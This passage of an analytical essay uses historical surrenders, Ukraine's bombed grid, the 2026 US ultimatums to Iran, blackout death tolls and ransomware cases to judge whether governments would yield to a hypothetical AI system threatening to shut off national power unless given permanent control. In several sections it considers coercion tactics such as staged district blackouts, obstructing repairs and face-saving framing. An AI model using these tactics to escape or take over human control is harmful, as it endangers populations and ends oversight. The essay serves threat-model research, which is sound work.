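An elected government would probably reach that point sooner, because a loss of water would kill many of the people it was trying to save. Japan's example therefore probably overstates how much suffering such a government would accept. On 11 August the American air force adopted a plan that gave priority to attacking the railways, which could have put almost half the population at risk of starvation, but Japan surrendered before the bombers could carry it out. The historical record therefore does not show whether Japan's leaders would have held out against a sudden loss of the systems that kept people alive.

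Britain in 1940 had more hope than Japan in 1945. It had a navy, an air force and the Channel, and its ministers thought any terms Hitler offered would take away what they were fighting for. But some people in both countries talked as if they would resist whatever the odds. Churchill said going down fighting would be no bad thing. Kawabe wrote on 9 August that the whole Japanese people should perish rather than lose their pride. This sounds like what psychologists call a sacred value, which people refuse to trade for anything else. Yet Kawabe accepted the emperor's decision the next day. Churchill was never tested in the same way, because Germany did not invade.

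### Whether an AI system could offer such terms

Both governments faced human enemies whose aims they could try to read. British ministers had seen Hitler break the promises he made at Munich. Japan's leaders had the Potsdam Declaration and Byrnes's reply, and could guess what the Americans needed. American commanders doubted that Japan's forces would comply with a surrender, so they had a practical reason to keep an emperor who could order it. Even so, the British misjudged Germany's timetable, and Japan's army convinced itself that Stalin would not attack yet. A government would have even less evidence about the aims of an AI system that had never governed anyone, and its apparent aims might be feigned.

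The system would also struggle to leave a state's core value partly protected, because it demands that value itself. It could offer to leave parliaments, courts and armies in place, and ministers who had lost all other hope might accept that, as Suzuki accepted Byrnes's reply. Taking comfort from such an offer would be dangerous, because Japan's occupation ended in 1952, whereas the AI system would be demanding control that people could never end. By Halifax's own test, a government should refuse, since its independence would be at stake. A smaller opening demand, comparable to ceding Gibraltar, would be more likely to divide a sensible cabinet.

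Japan's response to Hiroshima also suggests that a single demonstration may not be enough to make a state yield. Kawabe said after the war that the full shock had not reached Tokyo because the bomb had fallen elsewhere. If the system blacked out one mid-sized city for an hour, ministers in the capital might similarly ask for an investigation and doubt that it could do the same everywhere. British ministers argued for three days, and they could meet in person and telephone their allies. The Japanese council first met three days after Hiroshima, so a 72-hour deadline would have expired before its members met to discuss the demand.

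A government that decided to surrender would still need others to carry out the decision. Frank distinguishes Japan's decision to surrender from its armed forces' compliance, and notes that the two may have different causes. The commanders in China and Southeast Asia at first announced that they would not comply, even though they answered to an emperor whom many Japanese regarded as a living god. It took several days to be sure that the forces would lay down their arms. A prime minister who ordered engineers and soldiers to give up every means of shutting down an AI system would have far less authority over them, and a few refusals could be enough to leave humans with a way to shut it down.

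## Threats against electricity: Ukraine since 2022 and Iran in 2026

British ministers in 1940 and Japan's leaders in 1945 worried mainly about bombs, invasion and hunger. Two wars of the 2020s resemble the 72-hour ultimatum more closely because they involve attacks or threatened attacks on electricity supplies. Russia has been bombing Ukraine's power grid since 2022, and Ukraine has not accepted its terms. In spring 2026 the United States threatened to destroy Iran's power plants unless it reopened a shipping lane, and Iran agreed to a ceasefire and to let ships through.

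### Ukraine's damaged grid

Russia began its first large campaign against Ukraine's electricity supply on 10 October 2022 and has kept hitting power stations, substations and heating plants since. In June 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that strikes had destroyed nine gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak consumption. That September, UN human rights monitors reported that experts expected power cuts of four to 18 hours a day in the coming winter. In January 2026 the mayor of Kyiv said a strike had left about half of the capital's apartment buildings without heating, and he advised residents to leave the city temporarily if they could. Power cuts have become so routine that the Ukrainian news agency UNN puts a link to outage schedules beside the exchange rates at the top of articles such as *Half of Ukrainians are not ready to make territorial concessions*.

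Russia has mostly attacked the grid as part of a wider war, rather than offering to spare it if Ukraine made a single concession by a set date. Ukrainians therefore had little reason to think yielding would bring the electricity back for good. They could also repair equipment, shoot down some missiles and import power from their neighbours. An AI system that ran the grid's computers might be able to obstruct repairs, so the hypothetical shutdown could probably get worse than what Ukraine has experienced.

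### What Ukrainians say they would give up

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has asked the same question about territory since May 2022. In KIIS's *Readiness of the Ukrainian population for territorial concessions*, respondents choose which of two statements they agree with more. The first is that Ukraine "may give up some of its territories" to achieve peace as quickly as possible and keep its independence. The second is that it should give up none under any circumstances, even if the war lasts longer and independence comes under threat.

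| Date of survey | Ukraine may give up some territory | Ukraine should give up none |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | 8–10% | 82–87% |
| May 2024 | 32% | 55% |
| Early October 2024 | 32% | 58% |
| February to March 2025 | 39% | 50% |
| Early October 2025 | 38% | 54% |
| November to December 2025 | 33% | 53% |

Opinion barely changed during the first winter of attacks. In *58% of Ukrainians are against territorial concessions* (Censor.NET), KIIS calls the year to May 2023 "relatively stable". *Majority of Ukrainians against territorial concessions* (Interfax-Ukraine, 2024) reports that willingness to give up territory then rose to 19% by the end of 2023 and 26% in February 2024. *Over half of Ukrainians stand firm against any territorial concessions* (Ukrinform) shows that it was about four times its original level by early 2025.

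The blackouts may not have caused this softening. The research site Re: Russia (2024) dates it to the months after Ukraine's summer offensive of 2023 failed, when Ukrainians lost much of their hope of winning the land back. Loss of hope had mattered in Japan in 1945 too. Damage to the grid could still have contributed. Willingness rose by six points between February and May 2024, when Russia was destroying power stations fastest. But willingness then stayed at 32% until October, through a summer of long outages, which is hard to explain if outages were driving opinion.

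Ukrainians also distinguished between kinds of concession. In the poll of late 2025, reported in *53% of Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions*, 39% would accept freezing the front line if Ukraine did not formally recognise any occupied land as Russian. Only 25% would accept formal recognition of some territories as Russian, and 18% would hand over land that Ukraine still held. A freeze would leave Ukraine's legal claim intact and its defences where they are, so a later government could still try to recover the occupied land. Handing over land that Ukraine still held would mean giving up fortified towns, which a later government would have to retake by force. The least popular option was the one that would most weaken Ukraine in a future war, as the loss of its border forts weakened Czechoslovakia.

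Since January 2026, KIIS has asked about that kind of concession. UA.News' *A consistent number of Ukrainians refuse to give up the Donbas* (2026) describes the proposal in the question. Ukraine would withdraw from the parts of the Donbas it still controls, including Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, and Russia would take them over, in return for security guarantees from the United States and Europe. In late January, 52% rejected this outright, 31% would accept it as a difficult compromise and 9% would accept it easily, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Most Ukrainians against giving up territories for security guarantees* (2026). By October, 61% rejected it and 35% were open to it, although Russia had since intensified its attacks on infrastructure.

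So resistance to giving up the Donbas grew during 2026, by more than the four-point margin of error that KIIS gives for such polls. Much of Kyiv had no heating in January, so the cold might have weakened opposition by a few points that month. Alternatively, opinions about the proposed guarantees could have changed between the two polls. Interfax-Ukraine's *Majority of Ukrainians oppose ceding Donbas for security guarantees* (2026) reports that when KIIS asked in October how long people were willing to endure the war, 62% said as long as necessary.

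The regional results count against the idea that suffering weakens resolve evenly. In October, 66% of people in Kyiv rejected the Donbas proposal, compared with 51% in the east, where most respondents came from the Kharkiv region. In an earlier KIIS poll, support for a freeze similarly rose from 26% in the west to 46% in the east, according to Euromaidan Press' *KIIS*. People near the front and in the capital have both lived with power cuts, but those near the front have more to fear from continued fighting. However, the regions also differed in their politics long before the war.

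Other polls found majorities for a compromise. bne IntelliNews' *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively* (2026) reports a KIIS survey in which 61% would support a deal involving territorial concessions if it came with security guarantees, reconstruction and European Union membership by 2027. The Moscow Times' *Половина украинцев заявила социологам о готовности уступить территории ради мира* (2026) reports that Active Group found 51.7% would allow a territorial compromise to end the war. But the German broadcaster DW reports that KIIS found 75% rejected an American plan that included withdrawal from the Donbas.

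Much of this variation seems to depend on whether respondents believe the assurances they would get in return, such as guarantees from other countries. Russia Matters notes that Ukrainians do not rate the reliability of such guarantees highly, and concludes that Ukrainian society is far from exhausted enough to be coerced into capitulation. KIIS's executive director, Anton Hrushetsky, describes the choice as surrendering now, with a nearly inevitable risk of genocide later, or resisting in the hope of acceptable terms. People who think this way believe that a, the inequality's term for the chance of punishment after complying, is very high. No outside party could guarantee an AI system's promises as Europe might guarantee Russia's.

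Ukrainians were asked about a milder demand than an AI system would make. In KIIS's standard wording, giving up territory would preserve independence, whereas an AI system would be demanding independence itself, which suggests that fewer people would agree to its terms. But no respondent was facing the sudden and complete loss of power and water, and the decision would belong to ministers, who could yield against the wishes of most voters. The polls also leave out people in occupied areas and those who have gone abroad since the invasion. Because they are conducted by mobile phone, they may miss some people whose phones have no power or signal.

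### The ultimatums to Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran fired on Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and scared most commercial ships away from the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas normally passes. On 11 March President Trump told reporters that the United States could take apart Iran's electricity supply within an hour and that rebuilding it would take 25 years, but that he would rather not do it.

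Ten days later he made the threat explicit. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump threatens Iran with power plant strikes over Hormuz oil blockade* quotes his post of 21 March, which gave Iran 48 hours to "FULLY OPEN, WITHOUT THREAT" the strait. Otherwise, he wrote, the United States would destroy Iran's power plants, beginning with the largest. Iran's military command said the next day that it would respond to such strikes by attacking American energy, information technology and desalination sites across the region.

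The deadline passed with the strait still closed. Over the following two weeks, Trump extended his threats to bridges and water treatment plants while Pakistan carried proposals between the two governments. Iran rejected a 15-point American plan that would have ended its nuclear programme and limited its missiles. In early April it rejected a 45-day ceasefire and replied with a ten-point proposal of its own. On 6 April, Trump threatened to destroy every bridge and power plant in Iran within four hours. He set a deadline of 8 p.m. Washington time on 7 April for a deal to reopen the strait, and wrote that morning that "a whole civilization will die tonight".

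Iranian officials were defiant. According to NPR's *U.S. and Iran agree to 2-week ceasefire* (2026), President Masoud Pezeshkian said that more than 14 million Iranians had registered to sacrifice their lives and that he was willing to die too. A deputy minister called on young people, artists and athletes to form human chains beside the power plants. Less than two hours before the deadline, the two governments agreed to a two-week ceasefire, during which ships could pass safely through the strait. Pezeshkian's language was at least as absolute as that of the Japanese officers who talked of national death in August 1945, and as in Japan, it did not predict what the government would do.

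Iran's concession was smaller than the one Trump had demanded in March. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said ships would pass under Iranian military management, and Iran wanted to charge them fees. By 9 April Iran was stopping ships again and blaming Israeli attacks on Lebanon. Under Sechser's coding, the March ultimatum would probably count as a failure and the April one as partial compliance.

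Talks in Islamabad failed on 12 April, and the next day the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. The ceasefire mostly held, and on 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum that declared the war over. The text in Axios' *READ* (2026) required Iran to use its "best efforts" to let commercial ships pass free of charge, but only for 60 days. The United States would lift its blockade within 30 days and let Iran sell oil while the two sides negotiated a final agreement. It also promised to release frozen Iranian funds and help draw up a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion.

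### Passage, uranium and missiles

Taken one at a time, the demands give some support to the conclusion that the threat to Iran's electricity won the concession Iran could later reverse but not the irreversible ones.

| American demand | How Iran could undo the concession | Iran's response up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Let ships through the strait | Threaten ships again | Agreed in April and June, then closed the strait again |
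| Promise not to build nuclear weapons | Break the promise | Reaffirmed it in June |
| Give up its highly enriched uranium | Enrich diluted uranium again, if it stayed in Iran | Accepted dilution in Iran in principle, refused to send the uranium abroad |
| Stop enriching uranium for good | Restart, if it kept the equipment and staff | Refused a permanent ban, was open to a temporary halt |
| Limit its missiles | Rebuild them | Rejected the plan that included this, and the June text left it out |

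Iran treated a demand to dilute its enriched uranium at home differently from a demand to ship it abroad. The June memorandum made dilution inside Iran, under international supervision, the minimum method in a procedure that the two sides had yet to agree on. Some news reports, including an Associated Press story carried in Local 10's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), overstated this by saying that the memorandum called for Iran to dilute its stockpile. Iran could enrich diluted uranium again if it had working centrifuges, but it could not easily get back uranium that had left the country. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Trump still seemed to want the diluted material shipped elsewhere and that Iran wanted to keep it.

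Enrichment followed a similar pattern. Trump had demanded a permanent ban, but suggested in June that he would accept a 15-year suspension. Davenport writes that Iran was open to a suspension but wanted a shorter one. Both sides were therefore willing to discuss a concession that would expire. Missiles disappeared from the bargaining, although destroying them had been one of the main American and Israeli aims. The memorandum limited the final negotiations to the subjects it listed, and missiles were not among them.

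A serious objection to reading these results as a test of reversibility is that the ultimatums threatening Iran's power plants demanded only that the strait reopen. Iran never had to choose between keeping its electricity and ending enrichment, so nobody knows what it would have done. The closest test came on 8 April, when US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that America would bomb nuclear sites again if Iran did not surrender its uranium voluntarily. Iran kept the uranium, but Hegseth had threatened nuclear sites, not power plants.

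Iran also made its limited nuclear concessions in exchange for oil sales, unfrozen money and a reconstruction plan. The Associated Press described the oil waivers as a major concession by Washington. Because the deal combined these incentives with a threat, it is weak evidence of what the threat alone could have achieved. Stalin's offer to Lithuania in 1939 poses the same problem.

The demands differed in value as well as in permanence. Iran had closed the strait only a few weeks before, partly as leverage, whereas it had spent decades and enormous sums on its nuclear programme. It might have refused to give up enrichment even if it could have restarted it the next day.

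### From the July collapse to December

The June agreement did not last. According to Davenport, the ceasefire broke down about two weeks after its announcement, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. Heavier fighting followed on 8 July. On 13 July, RFE/RL's *Trump Threatens To Take Control Of Hormuz Strait* reported new air strikes and Trump's suggestion that America might become the strait's "guardian angel". A second American blockade began the next day.

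The 60 days for negotiating a final agreement ran out in mid-August with no sign that detailed nuclear talks had begun, according to WTOP's *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Threatens to Go On Offensive in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that a senior Iranian official told Reuters the country was moving to a "fully offensive" policy. Iran said it would keep the strait closed until the United States carried out the June agreement on Iran's terms.

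In September Iran proposed reopening the strait in stages over seven days, and later shortened the period to two days. The United States would first have to end the blockade, lift oil sanctions and release money. American officials rejected the September version because they wanted nuclear concessions earlier, according to a New York Times report summarised in Antena 3's *Iranul anunță că ar putea redeschide Strâmtoarea Ormuz în două zile*. Attacks on shipping continued throughout, with more than 35 in October.

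By late November the stockpile had become the main obstacle. Profile's *Переговоры США и Ирана зашли в тупик из-за споров об уране* (2026) cites a source who said that Washington wanted a detailed plan for eliminating the uranium and a written guarantee that enrichment would not resume, while Iran refused to send the uranium abroad. On 4 December Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions in full. Trump said he no longer needed a deal because the blockade was working. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that the blockade had turned back 163 ships and that oil prices were more than 30% above their prewar level.

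These months count against the simple version of the claim about reversibility. Iran could have revoked passage through the strait as easily in December as in April, but it refused to grant it despite air strikes, a long blockade and repeated threats. The strait's value as leverage had changed. The Korea Times' *US, Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz and end US blockade* (2026) reports that neither side wanted to be the first to surrender its leverage. A country that reopens a strait can close it again, but in the meantime its enemy can sweep the mines, move ships into position and benefit from the open passage. Lending computing power to an AI system carries the same risk.

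A concession that can be reversed is also worth less to the coercer. Iran could answer a broken promise by closing the strait, and the United States could answer one by restoring the blockade, so each had some means of enforcing the bargain, and both used them within weeks. An AI system that wanted permanent safety from human interference would gain little from such a deal, except as a first step towards a larger one.

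### Why Iran might have agreed in April

The timing of the April ceasefire suggests that Trump's deadline mattered. Iran rejected a temporary ceasefire and demanded a complete end to the war, but only a day or two later it accepted a two-week pause, hours before the deadline after which Trump had promised to destroy its infrastructure. Several other things could also explain why Iran accepted.

The war had already done great damage to Iran. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets and sunk over 90% of Iran's regular fleet. CityNews' *US, Israel and Iran agree to a 2-week ceasefire* (2026) puts the death toll in Iran at more than 1,900 by late March. Any government might welcome a pause after such losses. But most of this damage had happened by the time Iran said no, so it cannot easily explain why Iran changed its answer within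 two days. It would, however, have made a threat of further destruction more believable.

Pakistan's mediation let Iran agree without appearing to obey Trump, because Iran could say it was accepting a neighbour's proposal. The mediators could also leave the terms vague enough for each side to describe them differently. Iran's Farsi version of the plan included "acceptance of enrichment", a phrase missing from the English versions that its diplomats gave to journalists. Such ambiguity helps a proud government back down. It would help a cabinet less if an AI system demanded the passwords to a data centre, because the system could test within seconds whether they worked.

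Trump also had strong reasons to stop. The closure of the strait was raising fuel prices in an election year, and the United States had reportedly pressed Pakistan to arrange a truce. When the ceasefire came, Trump called Iran's ten points a workable basis for negotiation, although they included an end to sanctions. He later dismissed the Farsi version as fraudulent. Both governments may therefore have retreated at the same time in April, with the ultimatum giving them an occasion to do so.

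Iran and the United States both claimed to have won. Iran said in April that it had forced the United States to accept its plan. In June, Trump said that the memorandum "achieves everything we set out to accomplish", according to PBS's *What's in the agreement to end the U.S. war in Iran*. Members of both American parties criticised it as a victory for Iran. In November, Iran's first vice president described new American messages as "an acknowledgement of our victory", as Khaleej Times' *Iran says in 'intensive' negotiations with US to avert war via mediators* (2026) reports. Such claims are poor evidence of who gave way, but being free to make them may help a government to comply. An AI system could likewise let ministers announce a "partnership" or a temporary arrangement.

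Trump faced constraints that an AI coercer might not. American voters were paying more for petrol. Legal experts told NPR that destroying civilian infrastructure on such a scale would be a war crime, and the human chains at the power plants could discourage an attack only if the attacker minded killing the people in them. An AI system with no electorate and no concern for its reputation would be harder to restrain in these ways, so the Iranian case may make resisting an AI look easier than it would be.

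### Threatening the coercer in return

Iran answered the March ultimatum with a deterrent threat against things its enemies needed. The threat was credible because Iran had just carried out a similar one. After Israel attacked Iran's major gas field, Iran hit Ras Laffan, an industrial city in Qatar that processes about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, and caused damage that will take years to repair. The Gulf states depend on desalination plants for much of their drinking water. If the United States had attacked Iran's electricity, Iran's retaliation could have left several American allies short of power and water.

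It is unclear whether this counter-threat protected Iran's power plants. Trump let his first deadline pass, perhaps because he feared what Iran might do to the Gulf, but mediators were also at work by then and he said talks were going well. Two weeks later he repeated the threat in stronger terms, so any deterrent effect had limits.

Iran also undermined its assurance. Hours after the April ceasefire, Kuwait said an attack by 28 Iranian drones had severely damaged three power and desalination plants. If Iran was going to attack its neighbours' water supply anyway, the United States and its allies had less to gain by sparing Iran's.

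Most of the targets Iran named were in neighbouring countries, whose people would have suffered much of the harm. Those countries' governments had reason to press Washington for restraint, which gave Iran influence over a country whose own power plants it could not easily reach. A government threatened by an AI system could try something similar only if the system, or people it cared about, needed something the government could destroy, such as the electricity supply to the system's data centres.

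## What blackouts and ransomware show about the force of a shutdown threat

The force of a threat to cut off electricity depends largely on how long the power would stay off. Storms and accidents have left whole regions without power for between ten hours and several months, and researchers have estimated how many people died. Criminals regularly lock the computers of hospitals, pipelines and government departments and demand money to unlock them, so many organisations have already had to decide whether to give in to digital coercion.

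### How a power failure spreads

In a cascading failure, the loss of one system disables others that depend on it. At 12.33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, most of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Trains, traffic lights, cash machines, phones and internet access failed across both countries, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do – and do not – know about the blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025). The association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026), traced the blackout to a combination of technical faults, including gaps in voltage control and power stations that disconnected one after another. Heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the final collapse took about 90 seconds.

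For the first few hours, reserves hide much of the damage. Phone masts have batteries, raised tanks keep water flowing to homes, and hospitals switch to diesel generators. But refilling those reserves usually takes electricity. Water companies need it to pump water back into the tanks, and filling stations need it to pump fuel. A shop may have plenty of food but no way to take card payments, and its customers cannot withdraw cash.

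Texas went through the next stage in February 2021, when extreme cold disabled power stations and grid operators cut off customers to prevent a total collapse. The official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), found that some gas wells lost power, which reduced the fuel supply to gas-fired power stations. Burst pipes and power cuts lowered water pressure, and the authorities told more than 14 million people to boil their water. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. BuzzFeed News reported that hospitals with emergency power and unreliable water admitted patients slowly, so waiting ambulances could not answer every call.

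After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the power was out for so long that backup supplies became a problem too. In *Summary of Hurricane Maria NCST Investigation Progress*, Main and Dillard (2025) give preliminary findings from a US government investigation. Every hospital surveyed had backup electricity, but at many it did not run the lifts or the air conditioning. Staff at one hospital worried that their generators would break down after running for many days. A month after the storm, only nine of the island's 68 hospitals had their power back, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*, and dialysis centres appear to have lacked generator fuel, clean water and working phones.

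Main and Dillard found that infrastructure operators blamed slow repairs on a lack of fuel, temporary power, repair services and communications, so each broken system delayed the repair of the others.

Many backup batteries and storage tanks would outlast the hour-long blackout in the 72-hour ultimatum. The blackout would prove that the AI could cut the power, but ministers would learn very little from it about a month without electricity, so they might underestimate the threat.

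### Why a grid is hard to restart

Most large power stations need electricity to start, according to FERC, the US federal energy regulator. After a total blackout, engineers have to begin with the few that can start by themselves, known as black-start units. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes how it would proceed in *Grid Insights Black Start* (2025). A black-start unit would supply power to a second generator nearby. Engineers would use the two to energise transmission lines, reconnect a limited number of customers and start more generators, creating a small working grid called an island. They would then have to join the islands together. Supply has to match demand closely throughout, because generators disconnect to prevent damage if the two differ too much.

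Spain had eight islands (separately powered sections of the grid) running within three hours, although some black-start attempts had failed and some lines kept disconnecting, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission grid was working again shortly after midnight and Spain's by 4 a.m. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says it had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m. Both countries were helped by the rest of Europe's grid having stayed on.

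Texas might have had a much harder time restarting its grid after a total blackout. In the early hours of 15 February 2021, its operators had nine minutes to prevent the loss of another 17,000 megawatts of generation, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. They could import only slightly more than 1,000 megawatts. FERC notes that some black-start units were unavailable during the storm. A press article that Heins reposted in *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas* said that all 28 of the state's black-start units ran mainly on gas, and that a total blackout could have lasted weeks.

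An AI that still controlled the grid's circuit breakers could slow a restart further by disconnecting each island as engineers built it. But a slow restart also weakens the AI's assurance that giving in would end the blackout quickly. After a complete collapse, the AI could not restore power as soon as a government agreed to its terms, and the government might still wait days for electricity. A coercer that understood this would probably cut off a few districts at a time and keep the rest of the grid running.

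### Deaths in three blackouts

Official counts of deaths in a blackout usually include only those that someone has attributed to it, so researchers also estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would normally expect.

| Place and date | Time without power | Official count | Estimated excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, from September 2017 | 84 days on average | 64 at first, later 2,975 | Mostly about 3,000 to 3,500 |
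| Texas, February 2021 | 42 hours on average for those affected | 246 | 702 to 814 |
| Spain, April 2025 | About 10 hours | 7 | 147 to 167 over three days |
| Portugal, April 2025 | About 10 hours | 1 | No clear excess |

The Iberian blackout is the best guide to the effects of an outage alone, because the weather was mild. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. More than half were women aged 85 or over. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147, with a range that included zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess over the full week, possibly because some of those who died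 were so frail that they had only days to live. Four of the eight officially reported deaths resulted from carbon monoxide or fire, after people improvised light, heat or power.

In Texas it is harder to separate the effects of the outage from those of the cold. Insurance Journal (2022) breaks down the state's count of 246 deaths by cause. Dangerous roads killed 22 people and falls killed nine, and most of those deaths would probably have happened with the power on. The outage more likely caused the 19 deaths from carbon monoxide, since people ran generators, grills and cars to keep warm, and many of the 25 deaths from existing illnesses, which included cases of interrupted dialysis or oxygen treatment. Hypothermia killed 161 people, and the weather and the loss of heating must both have contributed to many of those deaths.

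The state's count is almost certainly too low. The state health department included a death only if a medical certifier had verified its link to the storm (Texas DSHS, 2021). Julius Gonzales, 80, drove to a dialysis appointment on 15 February and found the clinic closed because it had lost power. He died the next morning in a home he and his wife could not keep warm, but his death certificate gave the cause as cardiovascular disease. BuzzFeed News, which reported his case, estimated 702 excess deaths that week, with a range of 426 to 978. In HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022), the economist Ariel Karlinsky puts the number at 814.

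Both estimates include deaths from cold as well as from the outage. Karlinsky thinks the outage caused most of them, because neighbouring states had bad weather but kept their power and saw no such rise in deaths. Homes in some of those states may be better built for cold, so the comparison is imperfect. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* makes a closer comparison, between Texas nursing homes in the same storm. Of 1,174 homes, 231 reported losing power or water, and this loss was associated with a 0.13% higher mortality rate (range 0.03% to 0.23%).

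Hurricane Maria caused the longest blackout in US history in Puerto Rico, according to *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*. The official death toll rose from 64 to 2,975 after the island's government commissioned a study of excess deaths. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, counted 1,650 more deaths than in the same months a year earlier, but that count does not adjust for the many residents who had left the island. They cite a review of other estimates that accounted for this and suggested 3,000 to 3,500 deaths. *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change* gives a figure of 4,645, from a household survey with a range of 793 to 8,498.

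The hurricane's wind and water killed few of these people directly. NIST (2025), the agency running the investigation, surveyed relatives of people who died in the first two weeks. About a tenth of the deaths occurred on the day the storm arrived. Most of the dead had conditions such as heart disease, diabetes or kidney disease and had struggled to get care. The power cuts only partly explain that difficulty, because landslides, fallen trees and collapsed bridges cut off just over half the population from hospitals.

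The toll of 2,975 is about nine deaths for every 10,000 residents. At the same rate, a country of 60 million would lose about 54,000 people. That loss would be terrible, but the country would survive, and control over AI would keep nearly all its value (in the inequality, C would be large but d close to zero).

The death rate could be much higher if a whole country lost power at once. Some dialysis centres in Puerto Rico brought in generators and water filters from the mainland, and residents could leave. Texas had less help because the storm hit every city in the state at once. "There was no one coming," Darrell Pile, who helps coordinate emergency care around Houston, told BuzzFeed News.

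### Estimates for outages lasting months

Much larger numbers circulate for a national blackout, the best known being that 90% of Americans would die within a year. That claim goes back to a July 2008 congressional hearing about electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that could damage electronics over a huge area. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett had read an early copy of William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, in which most of the population dies, and he asked whether that was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a commission on the subject, replied that the country had no experience of such a loss. He thought about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could probably survive in a basically rural economy.

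Graham guessed how many people the land could support without modern infrastructure, but he did not model how an outage would unfold. His answer depends on the power staying off nearly everywhere, little help arriving from abroad, and people being unable to repair enough machinery or ration enough food to do much better than their ancestors. The Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, concluded in 2019 that a pulse would probably cause regional blackouts rather than a nationwide one. That finding makes Graham's scenario less likely, but it does not show how many people would die if the scenario occurred.

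No modern country has gone through a nationwide outage of many months without substantial outside help, so there is no real case to check the 90% figure against. A toll in the millions is conceivable, because cities cannot supply food or treat water for long without power. If an AI system quoted the 90% figure in its ultimatum, ministers would have good reason to doubt it but could not disprove it in three days.

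However, the worst harm would probably come late. Ten hours without power in Spain caused a rise in deaths that isn't visible in the weekly figures, while several days without power during a severe freeze killed hundreds in Texas. This supports Churchill's argument for refusing first and reconsidering later, except perhaps in extreme weather.

### Victims who paid and victims who refused

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money for the key. Many gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it. In four prominent cases, two American companies paid and two national governments refused.

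| Victim | Ransom | Answer | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | $4.4 million | Paid | Restarted the pipeline after five days |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $22 million | Paid | Weeks for the main services, months for others |
| Ireland's health service, 2021 | About $20 million | Refused | About four months |
| Costa Rica, 2022 | $10 million, later $20 million | Refused | About two months for tax and customs systems |

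Colonial's pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The attackers encrypted the company's business computers, and the company shut the pipeline down itself as a precaution. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the Senate that he paid the ransom because he wanted every available tool for restarting the pipeline quickly. Bloomberg reported that the decryption tool he bought was so slow that the company kept restoring systems from its own backups. The US government later seized about $2.3 million of the ransom.

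Change Healthcare, which processes prescriptions and insurance claims for much of the American health system, was hit by a ransomware attack. Andrew Witty, the head of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that he decided to pay the ransom to protect patients' data. After the payment, a second gang claimed to have the same data and demanded more money. The attack cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion in 2024. The ransom was less than 1% of that total and did not prevent the other losses.

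The Irish government said it would not pay, and doctors went back to pen and paper. Six days after the attack, the criminal gang Conti handed over the decryption key for free, perhaps because crippling a country's hospitals during a pandemic had brought it too much attention. Even with the key, the health service needed until September to restore nearly all its systems. In a review, the accounting firm PwC concluded that recovery would probably have taken considerably longer without the key. The Irish case therefore shows a state refusing, but not how much harm would have followed if the gang had withheld the key.

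Costa Rica is a better test because Conti did not give it a free decryption key. President Carlos Alvarado refused to pay and called the attack an attempt to destabilise the country during a change of government. His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on his first day in office and also refused. Importers and exporters had to use paper forms, and another gang attacked the public health system at the end of May. But the country still had electricity and water, so neither president had to weigh his refusal against mass deaths.

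The concern about reputation in Sechser's theory gave both governments a stronger reason to refuse than it gave the companies. A state that pays a ransom for one ministry's files shows criminals that its other ministries and hospitals may pay too.

### How often victims pay

The best figures on payment probably come from Coveware, which handles ransomware cases for victims and so knows whether its clients paid. The *Cyber Extortion Review* from Veeam, Coveware's owner, shows the average annual payment rate falling from 77.25% to 24% over seven readings, with a rate of 20% in the last quarter of 2025. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026) puts the rate for the second quarter of 2026 at a record low. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports a similar fall, from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025, using figures from Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency.

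By contrast, Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 48% of surveyed victims whose data the attackers had encrypted paid the ransom, close to the average of the past four years. The sources seem to differ because they count different victims. Coveware's cases include thefts of data that leave the victim's computers working, and Chainalysis has to rely partly on gangs' own claims about whom they attacked. The Sophos figure may be the most relevant to a shutdown, since those victims had lost the use of something they needed.

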